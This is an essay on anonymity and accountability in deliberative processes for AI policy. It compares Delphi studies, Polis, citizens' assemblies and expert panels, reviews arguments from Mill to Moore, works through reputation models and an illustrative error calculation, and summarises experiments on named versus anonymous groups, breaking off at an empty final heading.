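# Anonymity and accountability in deliberation about AI policy

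## Formats, terms and degrees of anonymity

Governments and companies that write rules for artificial intelligence often ask outside experts or ordinary residents for advice. The better processes involve deliberation, in which people weigh reasons and may change their minds before they recommend anything. Organizers have to decide early whether to attach participants' names to what they say.

A government can collect answers without attaching names. In May 2026 California opened Engaged California, its digital democracy programme, to every resident, and in October it released a report on what they wanted from AI policy. The Governor's Office quoted several participants in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) without naming them. A government can instead convene a dozen named people, perhaps professors, company staff and campaigners, to argue in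 public, where anyone can later hold them to what they said.

Most real processes fall between these two, and describing them requires fairly exact terms. Anonymity means that a stated audience cannot link a contribution to a person. The audience may be the other participants, the public, or the convener, the body that designs and runs the process, chooses its questions and reports its results. Attribution means linking a particular statement, estimate or vote to a named person, so a published list of members is not attribution. Pseudonymity means using a lasting name other than one's legal name, so that a person can build a reputation without being identified. In *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation* (2018), the political theorist Alfred Moore gives the example of "Publius", the name signed to a set of essays about ratifying the United States Constitution.

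### How the formats run

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questionnaire several times. Between rounds, the convener sends everyone a summary of the panel's answers, usually with some of the reasons behind them, and each expert may then revise. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, a report for the RAND Corporation, where the method began, gave a reason for each part of the design. Anonymous questionnaires reduce the influence of dominant individuals. Controlled feedback, in which the convener passes on only a summary, reduces talk that serves personal or group interests. A statistical group answer, such as the median, eases the pressure to conform, because every opinion counts towards the result even if the experts still disagree widely at the end. According to Khodyakov (2023), in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, the rounds continue until the panel reaches consensus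 or the convener has run the planned number. A policy Delphi uses the same procedure to map disagreement over policy options rather than to reach consensus.

Polis is open-source software for much larger groups. Participants write statements of under 140 characters, and the software sends these out to other participants, who click agree, disagree or pass, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* explains. The convener supplies the opening question and usually some "seed" statements, and decides whether moderators must approve new statements before anyone can vote on them. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out what happens next. The software builds a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, compresses it into a two-dimensional map, and sorts people who vote alike into between two and five opinion groups. It then scores each statement $c$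 for agreement across the groups:

$$C(c)=\prod_{g}\frac{1+A(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}$$

Here $N(g,c)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who voted on the statement and $A(g,c)$ is the number who agreed with it. Suppose two groups have 98 voters each. If 89 people in one group and 9 in the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the same number of supporters is split evenly between the groups, it scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A statement that only one group likes will therefore rank low, however large that group is.

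In an alignment assembly, members of the public say, usually online, how AI should behave or how governments and companies should govern it. The term describes a purpose more than a procedure. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* announced the first pilots, with OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, and described their aim as getting public input to AI labs and policymakers within months. The organisation used Polis to gather topics for the pilots.

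A citizens' assembly is smaller and slower. The convener draws residents by lottery and balances the group to resemble the wider population. Members hear and question experts, some of whom they may choose themselves. They alternate between small tables and full sessions, and write recommendations. In *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, a chapter for the OECD, an intergovernmental body, Chwalisz says that members should have the final say over the wording and should normally meet in person for at least four full days.

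A deliberative poll also begins with a random sample, but its members do not have to agree on a text. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, researchers survey the sample, send out balanced briefing materials and invite people to one place for a weekend. Small groups with trained moderators work out questions, competing experts and politicians answer them, and the researchers then ask the original survey questions again. The poll's result is the change in individual answers. For a Europe-wide poll, Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, described an additional questionnaire on arrival, making three in all.

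Expert panels vary most, but they usually involve a small group of specialists who meet, discuss and issue recommendations together. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) describe several set procedures in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting such exercises in health research. In a consensus conference, specialists present the evidence to a neutral panel, which then writes the recommendations. In the nominal group technique, up to nine people write down ideas in silence, read them out in turn, clarify them and vote.

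### Four questions in place of one

The terms "anonymous" and "named" combine four separate questions: whether the convener publishes the list of members, whether anyone attaches names to particular contributions, whether the participants know one another, and whether the convener knows who they are. The answer to one does not determine the others. The table gives the usual answers, but there are exceptions to all of them.

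| Format | Published membership? | Attributed contributions? | Participants know one another? | Convener knows who they are? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Sometimes, after the last round | No; panellists see totals and unsigned reasons | No, in the strict version | Yes |
| Polis conversation | No | No; the data carry a number for each participant | Usually not | Only if it links votes to its own records |
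| Citizens' assembly | Afterwards, for members who consent | Within the room, not outside it | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberative poll | Not usually, though broadcasts may show faces | Survey answers no; some remarks, if broadcast | Yes, once they meet | Yes |
| Expert panel | Usually | Seldom; the report speaks for the panel | Yes | Yes |

Polis shows how much the last column can matter. Small and colleagues describe people joining "anonymously" by logging in through Facebook or Twitter, which hides their identity from the convener but not from Facebook. The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity* describes several other arrangements. If the convener requires no login, the software recognises a returning participant only by a cookie, a small file on that person's device. Someone who returns on another device counts as a new participant, and someone who keeps opening private browser windows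 can vote without limit. Single-use links keep out uninvited people without attaching names to votes. The convener can also attach an outside identifier to each participant, which links that person's votes to information in the convener's own database, such as age and gender.

Data without names can still identify people. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, the downloadable file lists each participant's votes under a number and puts the same number on any statements that participant wrote. The Project prefers conveners to publish the full file when a conversation ends, and to tell participants that they will. The number then works rather like a pseudonym for one conversation. A colleague who recognises the author of one distinctive statement can look up how that person voted on everything else.

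Moore splits anonymity into three properties. Traceability is whether an observer, such as a security agency, can covertly link a contribution to a real person. Durability is how hard it is to drop one identity and pick up another. Connectedness is whether a remark is openly linked to its author in other settings, where an employer or family may hear of it. Under the Chatham House Rule, people who attend a meeting may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it. This reduces connectedness, although everyone in the room knows who spoke. A Polis conversation without logins also has low connectedness, but participants can replace their identities so easily that nobody could build a reputation with one.

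Designs usually mix anonymity with identification. Strictly, only the researchers should know who sits on a Delphi panel, according to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*. Yet in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) credited many of their panellists by name while keeping the answers anonymous. Readers can infer little about anonymity from the label "modified Delphi", since *From Opinions to Outcomes* finds no accepted criteria for it and includes versions in which panellists meet face to face. Khodyakov describes an intermediate arrangement at RAND, where participants in online panels typically see a commenter's role, such as researcher or policymaker, but not their name.

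Formats in which participants meet face to face can also include anonymous or private stages. Logullo and colleagues include the case of a three-day meeting whose members sat in a room together but voted by electronic keypad, so that nobody could tell who had voted which way. Citizens' assemblies keep much of their discussion private, although many people would place them at the "public" end. Under the OECD principles, small-group discussion is private, and the British charity Involve has observers sit at the back, out of the conversation at the tables. The public can inspect mainly the expert evidence, the briefing papers and the conclusions.

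For these reasons, the word "anonymous" on its own in a methods section is nearly useless. Logullo and colleagues ask organisers to state whether they planned anonymity, to whom they offered it at each step, and how they protected it.

### Who answers to whom

People often defend the use of names as a means to accountability, a term that also needs careful definition. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Advice on AI policy involves at least three such actors: the participants, the convener and the authority that commissioned the advice.

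Participants may answer to one another, to the organisations they come from, or to the public. Moore distinguishes being answerable inside a discussion, where others can demand reasons and get them, from being answerable for a vote or another use of power. A lasting pseudonym is enough for the discussion, but the forum has to know who cast a vote. Most participants in advisory processes have no decision-making power, so the case for requiring their names is weaker than it is for legislators, though it grows stronger as the advice comes closer to binding.

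The convener can be accountable even when every participant is anonymous. It can publish its questions, funding, recruitment method, materials and an evaluation. Arguably it should disclose more in an anonymous process, because a journalist who doubts the official summary can't call participants to check it. Chwalisz also wants a team independent of the commissioning authority to make the final decisions about how the process runs. In California, the same state government ran the exercise and would use the advice.

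Finally, the commissioning authority has to account for what it does with the recommendations, and putting participants on the record does nothing to make it reply. Under the OECD principles, it should commit publicly to responding or acting, and report on progress with the recommendations it accepts. Parliaments have an older version of this duty. The British government has two months to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), although it did not commission the report. The Californian commitment was looser, namely that the recommendations "will help guide policy decisions".

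### Four criteria

Candour is how closely what people say matches what they privately believe. Researchers cannot observe private beliefs, but they can randomly assign people to answer the same question either under their own names or untraceably, and then compare the average answers. The difference estimates how much being named changes a group's average answer. It does not show which individuals adjusted their answers, or prove that the untraceable answers were sincere, since people who will never have to defend an answer may give a careless one.

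A status effect occurs when rank, reputation or social group, rather than the argument, changes who speaks or who is believed. One test is to show readers the same argument about licensing AI developers, with a well-known professor's name on half the copies and a student's on the rest, and compare how persuasive they find it. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because a professor's record can be evidence that a factual claim is true, but this justification is much weaker when the argument contains everything a reader needs to judge it.

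Legitimacy has two meanings that writers on public participation easily confuse. In the first, a process is legitimate if it deserves acceptance by fair standards, such as an equal chance of selection and balanced evidence. An assessor can check this against a list like the OECD's. In the second, a process is legitimate if the people it affects accept it. A survey can measure this by describing the process to people who took no part and asking whether they would go along with a recommendation they dislike. The recommendation has to be one they dislike, because approval of a welcome result is weak evidence that they accept the process.

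Manipulability is how easily an outsider, a participant or the convener can shift the result by improper means. For an online vote, an analyst can take the real data, add invented voters who all favour one side, and count how many it takes to change a headline finding. That count is a fair measure of the vote's exposure to outsiders who vote many times. It does not cover manipulation by the convener, who can tilt the result without fake votes through the choice of question, seed statements or briefing papers.

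## The arguments for and against naming participants

The argument about naming participants is much older than Delphi studies or online voting. In nineteenth-century Britain, it was about whether people should vote openly. The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for openness in 1861, eleven years before Parliament introduced the secret ballot.

### Mill's case for the open vote

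Mill held that a vote is a trust. Because a voter exercises power over other people, he must vote for whatever he believes serves the public, and the public is entitled to watch him do it. Mill wrote that people should perform this duty "under the eye and criticism of the public", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) reproduces. He feared that secrecy would teach a voter that he may give his vote "simply as he feels inclined", a phrase that Moore quotes.

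People who expect to have to explain a choice work out beforehand what to say, and drop the options they cannot decently defend. Mill thought this would happen even if the audience was not wise, because people who disagree with public opinion are certain to be criticised and so have the most reason to find sound arguments before speaking. Private motives did not have to improve either, since a selfish voter could stay selfish as long as he acted on reasons he could state aloud.

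Mill made an exception for coercion. If a landlord or employer can punish people for their votes, open voting makes them answerable to him rather than to the public, and the secret ballot becomes the lesser evil. Mill thought that this power was fading in England and that selfish voting had become the greater danger. Jeremy Bentham had weighed the same considerations and judged secrecy generally suitable for elections. Mill's father, James Mill, agreed that a vote was a trust but saw no harm in secrecy.

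Much of this quarrel was over a factual question, who could punish whom, and in AI policy the answer varies within a single panel. A professor with a permanent post has little to fear from an AI company, but an engineer who works there may well hesitate to endorse a rule the company opposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two arguments for secrecy that hold even when coercion is rare on average. First, the people most exposed to coercion are usually those who depend most on others, so a rule that suits the average voter may fail them. Second, coercion can grow, and by the time it is worrying it may be too late to go back to secrecy. The second argument is stronger for published remarks than for votes, because a convener cannot withdraw a name once it has been published.

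How far Mill's argument applies to advisers depends on what the convener asks them for. An expert who tells a government which safety tests to require is judging on the public's behalf, which is fairly close to holding a trust. A resident who tells an online forum how a chatbot should talk to children may only be reporting a preference. If the convener wants to add up preferences, other participants have no strong claim to know who holds which.

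### Sackman's charge against Delphi

The fullest attack on anonymous expertise came from inside RAND, which invented the Delphi method. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the United States Air Force, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies from RAND and elsewhere and recommended that institutions stop using the conventional method until someone had validated it. Most of his complaints concern vague questions and poor sampling, but one short section is about accountability.

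Sackman described how everyone involved in a study can pass the blame for its results. The director can say he only followed a procedure and reported other people's opinions. No panellist can be identified in the result, so each can blame nameless colleagues for any finding he dislikes. The official who commissioned the study can say he had nothing to do with the answers. Yet the result carries the authority of all three. Sackman wanted directors to answer for flaws in the method and for overselling the results, panellists for lending their reputations to the study, and users for paying for such studies and taking the forecasts at face value.

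Sackman also thought that anonymity could shelter the interests of an elite, even without a conspiracy. Directors find it quickest to recruit colleagues and acquaintances, and people who work in a field tend to want it to look important. His example was a 1973 Delphi study of multinational computer systems, whose authors conceded that their 56 "eminent" panellists, typically active in the field, had probably leaned towards promoting it. He argued that if readers cannot see who answered, the director should have to prove that the panel is not a narrow circle. The same worry arises whenever people who build AI systems forecast how much those systems will matter.

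Sackman's last complaint was that Delphi suppresses argument. A panellist can complete every round without justifying anything, and in many studies only those with unusual answers have to give reasons. He wanted directors to press panellists with middling answers for reasons and to reward the outliers, particularly on new subjects that nobody knows much about.

Not all of these charges call for attributing answers to named panellists. If a panel names its experts but publishes only its median estimate, the director and the commissioning official can disown the result as easily as before. Publishing the membership and the method of selection would reveal a narrow circle without linking any answer to anyone. The complaint about missing argument is mostly about questionnaires, and a policy Delphi, which is designed to map disagreement, partly addresses it. The remaining charge is that a panellist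 can give a careless or self-serving answer and never hear of it again, and only some form of identification can address that. Sackman did not ask for full disclosure. He suggested that those who wanted to keep Delphi as an informal exercise mix it with personal confrontation and vary the type and degree of anonymity.

According to *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978), Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's originators, called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost wholly on misconception. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave an entire issue to responses. Helmer admitted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms, and he wanted researchers to study what degree of anonymity helps a panel most, among other questions.

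The defenders' more substantial reply was that Sackman had applied the wrong standard. Helmer (1977), in *Problems in futures research*, argued that the constraints of the subject force anyone who studies the future to rely on expert judgement. Linstone and Turoff (1975), who edited a large collection on Delphi, defined the method as a way of structuring group communication with "some degree of anonymity", and called it more an art than a science. On that view, Delphi is an alternative to the committee meeting and need not pass the tests of a scientific opinion survey.

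This is a fair answer to the charge that Delphi is unscientific, but it does little to answer the charge that Delphi is unaccountable, because a committee meeting usually has minutes and a list of those present. Helmer also claimed that experiments showed Delphi to be slightly better than other procedures, but OBrien reviewed the comparisons available by 1978 and found no consistent support for this claim.

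### Protection, and arguments without authors

The positive case for anonymity begins with the risk of reprisal. An adviser who fears losing a job, a grant or the goodwill of colleagues will temper what they say. Moore draws on the economist Timur Kuran, who calls the result preference falsification, in which people misstate their private preferences to fit what they take public opinion to be. Kuran saw two dangers. The hidden view may die out, because arguments for it become hard to find and people grow tired of disagreeing with everyone around them. It may also persist unnoticed until people suddenly express it openly, as Kuran thought had happened with discontent with Soviet socialism. If a panel agrees unanimously under real names, its convener cannot easily tell whether the members share a view or are being cautious.

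Anonymity also makes it easier to change one's mind. Joseph Martino, a forecaster quoted by OBrien, argued that unnamed panellists feel freer to abandon an earlier answer. The philosopher Brian Kogelmann, quoted by the Independent Institute, similarly argues that secrecy makes it easier for politicians to compromise, because voters dislike representatives who shift position.

Another argument for withholding names is that arguments should stand on their merits. In 1773 the German publisher Christoph Martin Wieland wrote that the most obscure person has as much right to speak as the president of an academy, if he has something clever to say. Hiding names from readers follows that principle and removes one source of status effects. Fear of embarrassment is another source of them. Moore cites Jane Mansbridge's study of a Vermont town meeting at which women were 49% of those present but made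 only 8% of the major statements of opinion.

Yet listeners learn more from a name than the speaker's status. The political theorist Danielle Allen, whom Moore discusses, points out that listeners who do not know the speaker cannot judge the speaker's interests and biases. If someone calls a proposed safety test unworkable, it matters whether that person works for a company that would have to run it. A convener can provide much of this information by disclosing participants' roles and financial interests but not their names, though in a small field a detailed description of someone's role may identify them.

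The risk of reprisal or embarrassment may not always distort answers. OBrien counted 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared anonymous with identified questionnaires, and 13 found no difference. But few people lose a job over an ordinary questionnaire, so the finding may not extend to advice that could cost an employer money.

### Why Moore rejects the simple trade-off

Both sides so far assume that a convener can hold participants accountable only by naming them, which makes them conform, and can free them from pressure only by keeping them anonymous, which lets them be careless or cruel. If so, the convener can only decide how much accountability to trade for freedom from pressure.

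Moore separates identity into several properties, and thinks that durability makes accountability possible while connectedness produces conformity. If you challenge an argument, you need the same contributor to come back under the same name, so that you can point out a contradiction or notice that no answer came, but you don't need to know where they work. The pressure to conform comes mainly from employers, friends and colleagues who might read a remark, and they can apply it only if they can connect the remark to the person who made it. A lasting pseudonym therefore allows accountability without most of the pressure to conform.

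He also argues that people who know one another in ordinary life often avoid confrontation, so real names may lead participants to challenge one another less often and reply less honestly. In his summary, people can easily evade accountability without durability, and they rarely demand it when there is connectedness.

Critics such as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the legal scholar Saul Levmore object that anonymity shields abuse. In Nussbaum's main example, classmates anonymously attacked two Yale law students on a message board. Moore replies that an intermediary can hold the real identities and disclose them to the authorities if someone breaks the law, while other participants see only pseudonyms. A Delphi convener already knows who every panellist is, and so could act as this intermediary.

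The analysis suggests an easy change to ordinary Delphi practice. Conveners usually circulate reasons unsigned, so panellists cannot tell whether someone who made a comment in the second round contradicted it in the third. If each panellist kept one invented name throughout, the others could follow that person's reasoning and question it. Over several rounds, the invented names would acquire reputations based only on what their holders had written on the panel.

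Moore offers this as a claim worth testing. He cites some evidence from the comment sections of news sites but calls it "far from decisive". His argument applies only to discussion, not to votes.

### What closed doors do to reasons

Mill expected publicity to improve people's reasons. Later theorists have been less sure, and their disagreement is relevant to panels whose members know one another but meet in private.

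Jon Elster, a political theorist, described what he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A speaker in front of an audience cannot justify a position by self-interest, so he appeals to the general good, whether or not he believes the argument. A company's representative on an AI panel would have to explain why light rules benefit the public, and other members could examine that explanation. Elster also saw a drawback, since an audience tends to replace impartial motives with passionate ones.

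Simone Chambers, in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), explained this mixed effect by separating two demands of publicity. The first, which she called Socratic, is that speakers examine and defend their views under questioning. The second, the democratic demand, is that they find reasons a wide public could share. Closed meetings tend to help with the Socratic demand, because people can think aloud and admit and withdraw weak points. They help less with the democratic demand, since a small group may settle on reasons that appeal only to those in the room. Before a large audience, speakers appeal to everyone, but often with shallow or flattering arguments that would fail under questioning.

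If Chambers is right, who attends a private meeting matters at least as much as its privacy. Company staff who meet alone can rely on reasons that they would have to defend if a trade unionist and a civil liberties lawyer were present. In *Secret Government*, Kogelmann (2021) similarly argues that legislators deliberate best behind closed doors, but only if outsiders can hold the legislature to account and the process for selecting its members is carefully designed.

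### Experts who care about their reputations

Economists have modeled some of these intuitions using committees whose members want to make the right decision but also want to look competent. In many of these models, nobody learns soon whether the decision was right, so observers have to judge members by something other than results. This describes AI policy reasonably well, since a licensing rule may take years to show its effects and nobody can see what would have happened without it.

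Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees as Active Audiences*, show how committee members can judge one another's ability. Each member investigates a proposal and privately decides whether it is good. Able members are right more often, so two able members agree more often than other pairs do. For illustration, suppose that half of all members are able, and that able members are right 90% of the time and the rest 60%. If two members agree, each should put the chance that the other is able at 56%. If they disagree, each should put it at 40%, so disagreement damages both reputations even though one of the two was right.

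A committee will therefore want to hide its disagreements from outsiders. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, found that concern for reputation leads members to show a united front and also makes the unconventional decision more attractive to them. The same numbers help explain the second result. If the committee adopts an unconventional measure only when both members favour it, outsiders who see it adopted know that the members agreed, and put each member's chance of being able at 56%. If the measure is rejected, the members may have disagreed, so the figure is only 47%. A member who wants to be thought able therefore has a reason to vote for the unconventional measure that is unrelated to its merits.

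*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) describes something like the united front among scientists who had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They had to choose between reaching a consensus and accurately reporting how far they disagreed, and concern for their credibility and authority influenced their choice.

Secret votes can have the opposite effect. In *Decision making in committees*, Levy (2007) models committees whose individual votes are hidden, so outsiders judge members by the group's decision. These members go along with any existing bias. For example, if reform requires a large majority, they vote against it more often than they would in public, plausibly because a member gets no personal credit for a bold vote that nobody sees. Levy's results differ from Visser and Swank's partly because Levy assumes that members know how able they are, while Visser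 and Swank assume that they don't but can share information before voting. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) presents a model in which members know their ability and can also share information, and tests it in the laboratory.

In these models, neither openness nor secrecy is always better. Levy finds that secrecy with the right voting rule may produce better decisions than openness. In her companion article, *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts*, she notes that decision makers may start hiding their private views once they are in public. Mattozzi and Nakaguma, in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, conclude that public voting does better when members' biases are large and secret voting does better otherwise. That would favour naming participants on a panel full of people with money at stake, but junior members of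 such a panel may also have the most to lose by speaking. Openness can also move the discussion out of sight. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that a committee forced to publish transcripts will hold private meetings beforehand.

Reputation also affects how hard members work, depending on who is judging them. In Swank and Visser's model, members who care about their colleagues' opinion prepare more, and this incentive is stronger in larger committees because having more colleagues allows a sharper comparison. Outsiders who see only the group's decision provide almost no incentive in a large committee, where one person's view hardly ever changes the outcome. Publishing a membership list would then do little to increase effort, while letting panellists see one another's signed answers might increase it considerably. However,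 members who expect their colleagues to arrive unprepared prepare less themselves. And if one answer seems much more likely than the other from the start, concern for colleagues' opinion leads members to say what everyone expects.

### An illustrative calculation

Naming may therefore improve each expert's work while biasing what the expert reports. A small example, with invented numbers, shows how these effects combine. Suppose that a government asks $n$ experts for the chance that a certain kind of AI system will cause a serious accident within ten years. Each expert privately arrives at an estimate $x$ and reports a figure $r$. There is also a respectable answer, $c$, which nobody would criticise. The expert chooses $r$ to minimise

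$$(r-x)^2+\lambda(r-c)^2$$

The first term is the discomfort of misreporting one's own view, and the second is the discomfort of standing out. The number $\lambda$ measures how much standing out matters by comparison. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r=\frac{x+\lambda c}{1+\lambda}$$

An expert's report $r$ is a weighted average of their private estimate $x$ and the respectable answer, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the respectable answer. For an anonymous expert, $\lambda$ is zero, so $r$ equals $x$.

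Suppose the true chance is 20%, the respectable answer is 5%, and $\lambda$ is 0.25 for a named expert, which moves each named estimate a fifth of the way towards 5%. If private estimates are right on average, named reports average 17%, which is 3 points too low. Suppose also that being named makes experts work harder, so that the standard deviation of their private errors falls from 20 points to 10. The shift towards 5% reduces the standard deviation of their reports to 8 points. The mean squared error of a panel's average is the square of its bias plus the variance of one report divided by $n$. This is $9+64/n$ for the named panel and $400/n$ for the anonymous one.

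The named panel is more accurate with up to 37 experts, and the anonymous panel is more accurate with 38 or more. With 12 experts, the typical error (the square root of these figures) is about 4 points with names and 6 without. With 100 experts, it is about 3 points with names and 2 without. Adding experts averages out errors caused by carelessness but doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

The crossing point depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

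| Assumption changed | Named panel's error | Anonymous panel's error | Naming wins with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9+64/n$ | $400/n$ | Up to 37 experts |
| Naming adds no effort | $9+256/n$ | $400/n$ | Up to 15; a tie at 16 |
| True chance is 35%, not 20% | $36+64/n$ | $400/n$ | Up to 9 |
| All experts share an error with a standard deviation of 4 points | $19.24+64/n$ | $16+400/n$ | Up to 103 |

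Even if naming participants doesn't make them work harder, it makes a small panel more accurate, because pulling every estimate towards the same respectable answer reduces the scatter. This works only while that answer is fairly close to the truth. When the gap between them doubles from 15 points to 30, an anonymous panel of 10 or more experts is more accurate than a named one. Anonymity is therefore most useful on questions where the respectable answer is furthest from the truth, and a convener usually can't identify those in advance.

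Experts can share an error if, for example, they have all read the same flawed forecast. A larger panel does not average such an error away, so the anonymous panel loses some of its advantage in numbers. Shading towards $c$ also removes a fifth of the shared error from the named reports, and once the standard deviation of that error reaches 5 points, naming does better at every panel size. But this assumes that $c$, the respectable answer, is independent of the error. If $c$ comes from the same flawed forecast and moves with the error point for point, shading corrects none of it, and the crossing point returns to between 37 and 38 experts. Extra effort might even increase the shared error, if named experts prepare by reading what everyone else has read.

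## Controlled experiments on named and anonymous groups

Real names might make advisers prepare more carefully, push their answers towards the respectable view, or both. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning people to named or anonymous groups and comparing what they do, but few have done so. Most have compared whole formats, such as a Delphi study and a meeting, which differ in several ways besides whether participants are named.

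### Accuracy

The best-known evidence for Delphi comes from *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), a review of experiments on the method. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five of the studies, lost in one and tied in two. Against statistical groups, in which a researcher averages the estimates of people who never interact, they won in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two.

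Both counts give a small study as much weight as a large one, and the five-to-one count is much weaker evidence than the twelve-to-two count. If Delphi were no better or worse than the alternative, each untied study would be a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as twelve to two would then occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as five to one about 22% of the time. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) left out two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced the count against discussion groups to three to one. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

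Neither count isolates the effect of anonymity. People in a statistical group never learn who else answered, so both sides of that comparison are anonymous, and Delphi's advantage must come from something else, probably feedback and revision. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reported that accuracy rises from round to round where researchers can check the answers, and that panellists' estimates converge mainly between the first and second rounds. A meeting attaches names to remarks, but it also lacks Delphi's private first estimates, written summaries and final median, any of which could explain the difference.

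A fairer test of anonymity compares Delphi with other structured procedures, which share some of its features. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms these procedures. They also cautioned that laboratory versions differ from the original idea of Delphi, partly because experimenters had not controlled how much panellists knew or what kind of feedback they received.

Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods for making group estimates. They randomly divided 227 University of Pennsylvania students into 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 groups for each method. Every group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. Members of Delphi groups answered twice at separate computers and could add comments. Members of nominal groups wrote estimates alone, talked around a table and then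 wrote final estimates alone. Members of prediction markets traded play-money contracts that paid out according to the right answer, and the last price served as the group's estimate. The remaining groups just held a meeting.

| Method | Anonymous to one another? | Could exchange reasons? | Private final estimates? | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes | Yes, in writing | Yes | 5.62 |
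| Nominal group | No | Yes, aloud | Yes | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Yes | No | No, only trades | 7.07 |
| Meeting | No | Yes, aloud | No | 7.21 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was more accurate than the meetings on two of the ten questions and never less accurate, while the markets were less accurate than the meetings on three. Anonymity alone would not explain why the markets did worse than Delphi, since both were anonymous. The two methods with the smallest errors both let people hear reasons and then answer privately, and only one of them was anonymous. Eleven groups per method are too few to establish that pattern or to rule out a modest benefit from anonymity.

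The students' own ratings were less favourable to Delphi. They found meetings and nominal groups more cooperative and more effective than either computer-based method. But Delphi members felt freer to participate than people in meetings did. They were also the most confident in their group's answers, while people in meetings were the least confident.

Graefe and Armstrong pointed out that their design favoured meetings, because no student had authority over another. They expected meetings to do worse in organisations with a hierarchy.

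### Status and participation

Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991), in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, ran an experiment with groups of one high-status member and three low-status members. Each group made comparable decisions in face-to-face meetings and by email. The high-status member dominated the meetings, particularly when the task fell within that person's expertise.

Much of this dominance came from speaking early. High-status members were more often the first to advocate a position in meetings, and first advocates had more influence than later speakers. By email, high- and low-status members shared the role of first advocate, and their influence became more equal. A convener could probably get some of this benefit without hiding anyone's name, by collecting a written proposal from every member before discussion starts.

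Email reduced the advantage of expertise as well as that of status, so the more equal influence was not necessarily an improvement.

Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information*, later ran three experiments with mixed-status groups and found that status differences persisted in both electronic and face-to-face groups. They suggested that status labels, and the impressions people form from them, matter more than the medium. If so, an online panel that displays "professor" or "student" beside each comment may reproduce the hierarchy of an in-person meeting. The RAND panels that Khodyakov describes, which show a commenter's role but not their name, may also preserve some of that hierarchy.

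Comparing email with meetings can't isolate the effect of names, because the medium changes too. Clark, Bordwell and Avery (2015), in *Gender and Public Issues Deliberations in Named and Anonymous Online Environments*, kept the medium the same and varied whether participants used their real names. The participants were 113 ninth-grade pupils in three honours government classes at a suburban high school in the American Midwest. Each pupil joined two online discussions, usually in groups of seven, and each discussion lasted two weeks. The first was about whether people convicted of a felony should lose the vote, and the second was about whether schools should be allowed to punish off-campus cyberbullying. Half the pupils used their real names in the first discussion and assigned screen names, such as "9 Red", in the second, while the other half did the reverse.

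Pupils contributed about as much under their own names (an average of 403 words and 4.35 opinions) as under screen names (408 words and 4.09 opinions). Based on the reported test, the margin of error on the difference in word count is about 42 words, so a difference much larger than 10% of the average length is unlikely. However, the teacher required every pupil to post at least four times in each discussion, which may have hidden a difference in how willing pupils were to speak at all.

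Clark and colleagues particularly wanted to know whether anonymity would help girls. In the full sample, girls wrote more than boys in both conditions, and the effect of switching to screen names did not differ significantly between the sexes. Clark and colleagues nevertheless concluded that anonymity evens out participation, based on the 75 pupils who had completed every questionnaire. When names were visible, girls in this group who thought their classroom unwelcoming to open discussion wrote much less than boys who thought the same. The gap closed as pupils' ratings of the classroom rose. When names were hidden, the pattern was no longer statistically significant.

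This is fairly weak evidence. A pattern can be statistically significant in one condition and not in another even if it differs little between them, and the estimates here are too imprecise to rule that out. The result in the smaller sample is also the opposite of that in the full sample, where girls wrote more than boys under their own names. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that pupils who chose to complete every survey may differ from the rest.

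They also reported a lasting benefit from starting anonymously. Pupils who had begun anonymously expressed an average of 5.09 opinions in the second discussion, against 4.09 for those who had begun with names. But the conditions were swapped for the second discussion, so the pupils who had begun anonymously were now using their real names and the others were anonymous. The difference could mean that anonymous practice builds confidence, but it is equally consistent with real names drawing out more opinions on cyberbullying.

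Girls' and boys' preferences differed much more. Among the 75 pupils, about two-thirds of the girls but only a fifth of the boys preferred the anonymous format for comfort in expressing opinions. Girls took part just as much under their own names but often liked it less. This matters more for adult volunteers than for pupils completing an assignment, since volunteers who feel uncomfortable can leave.

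### Candour and tone

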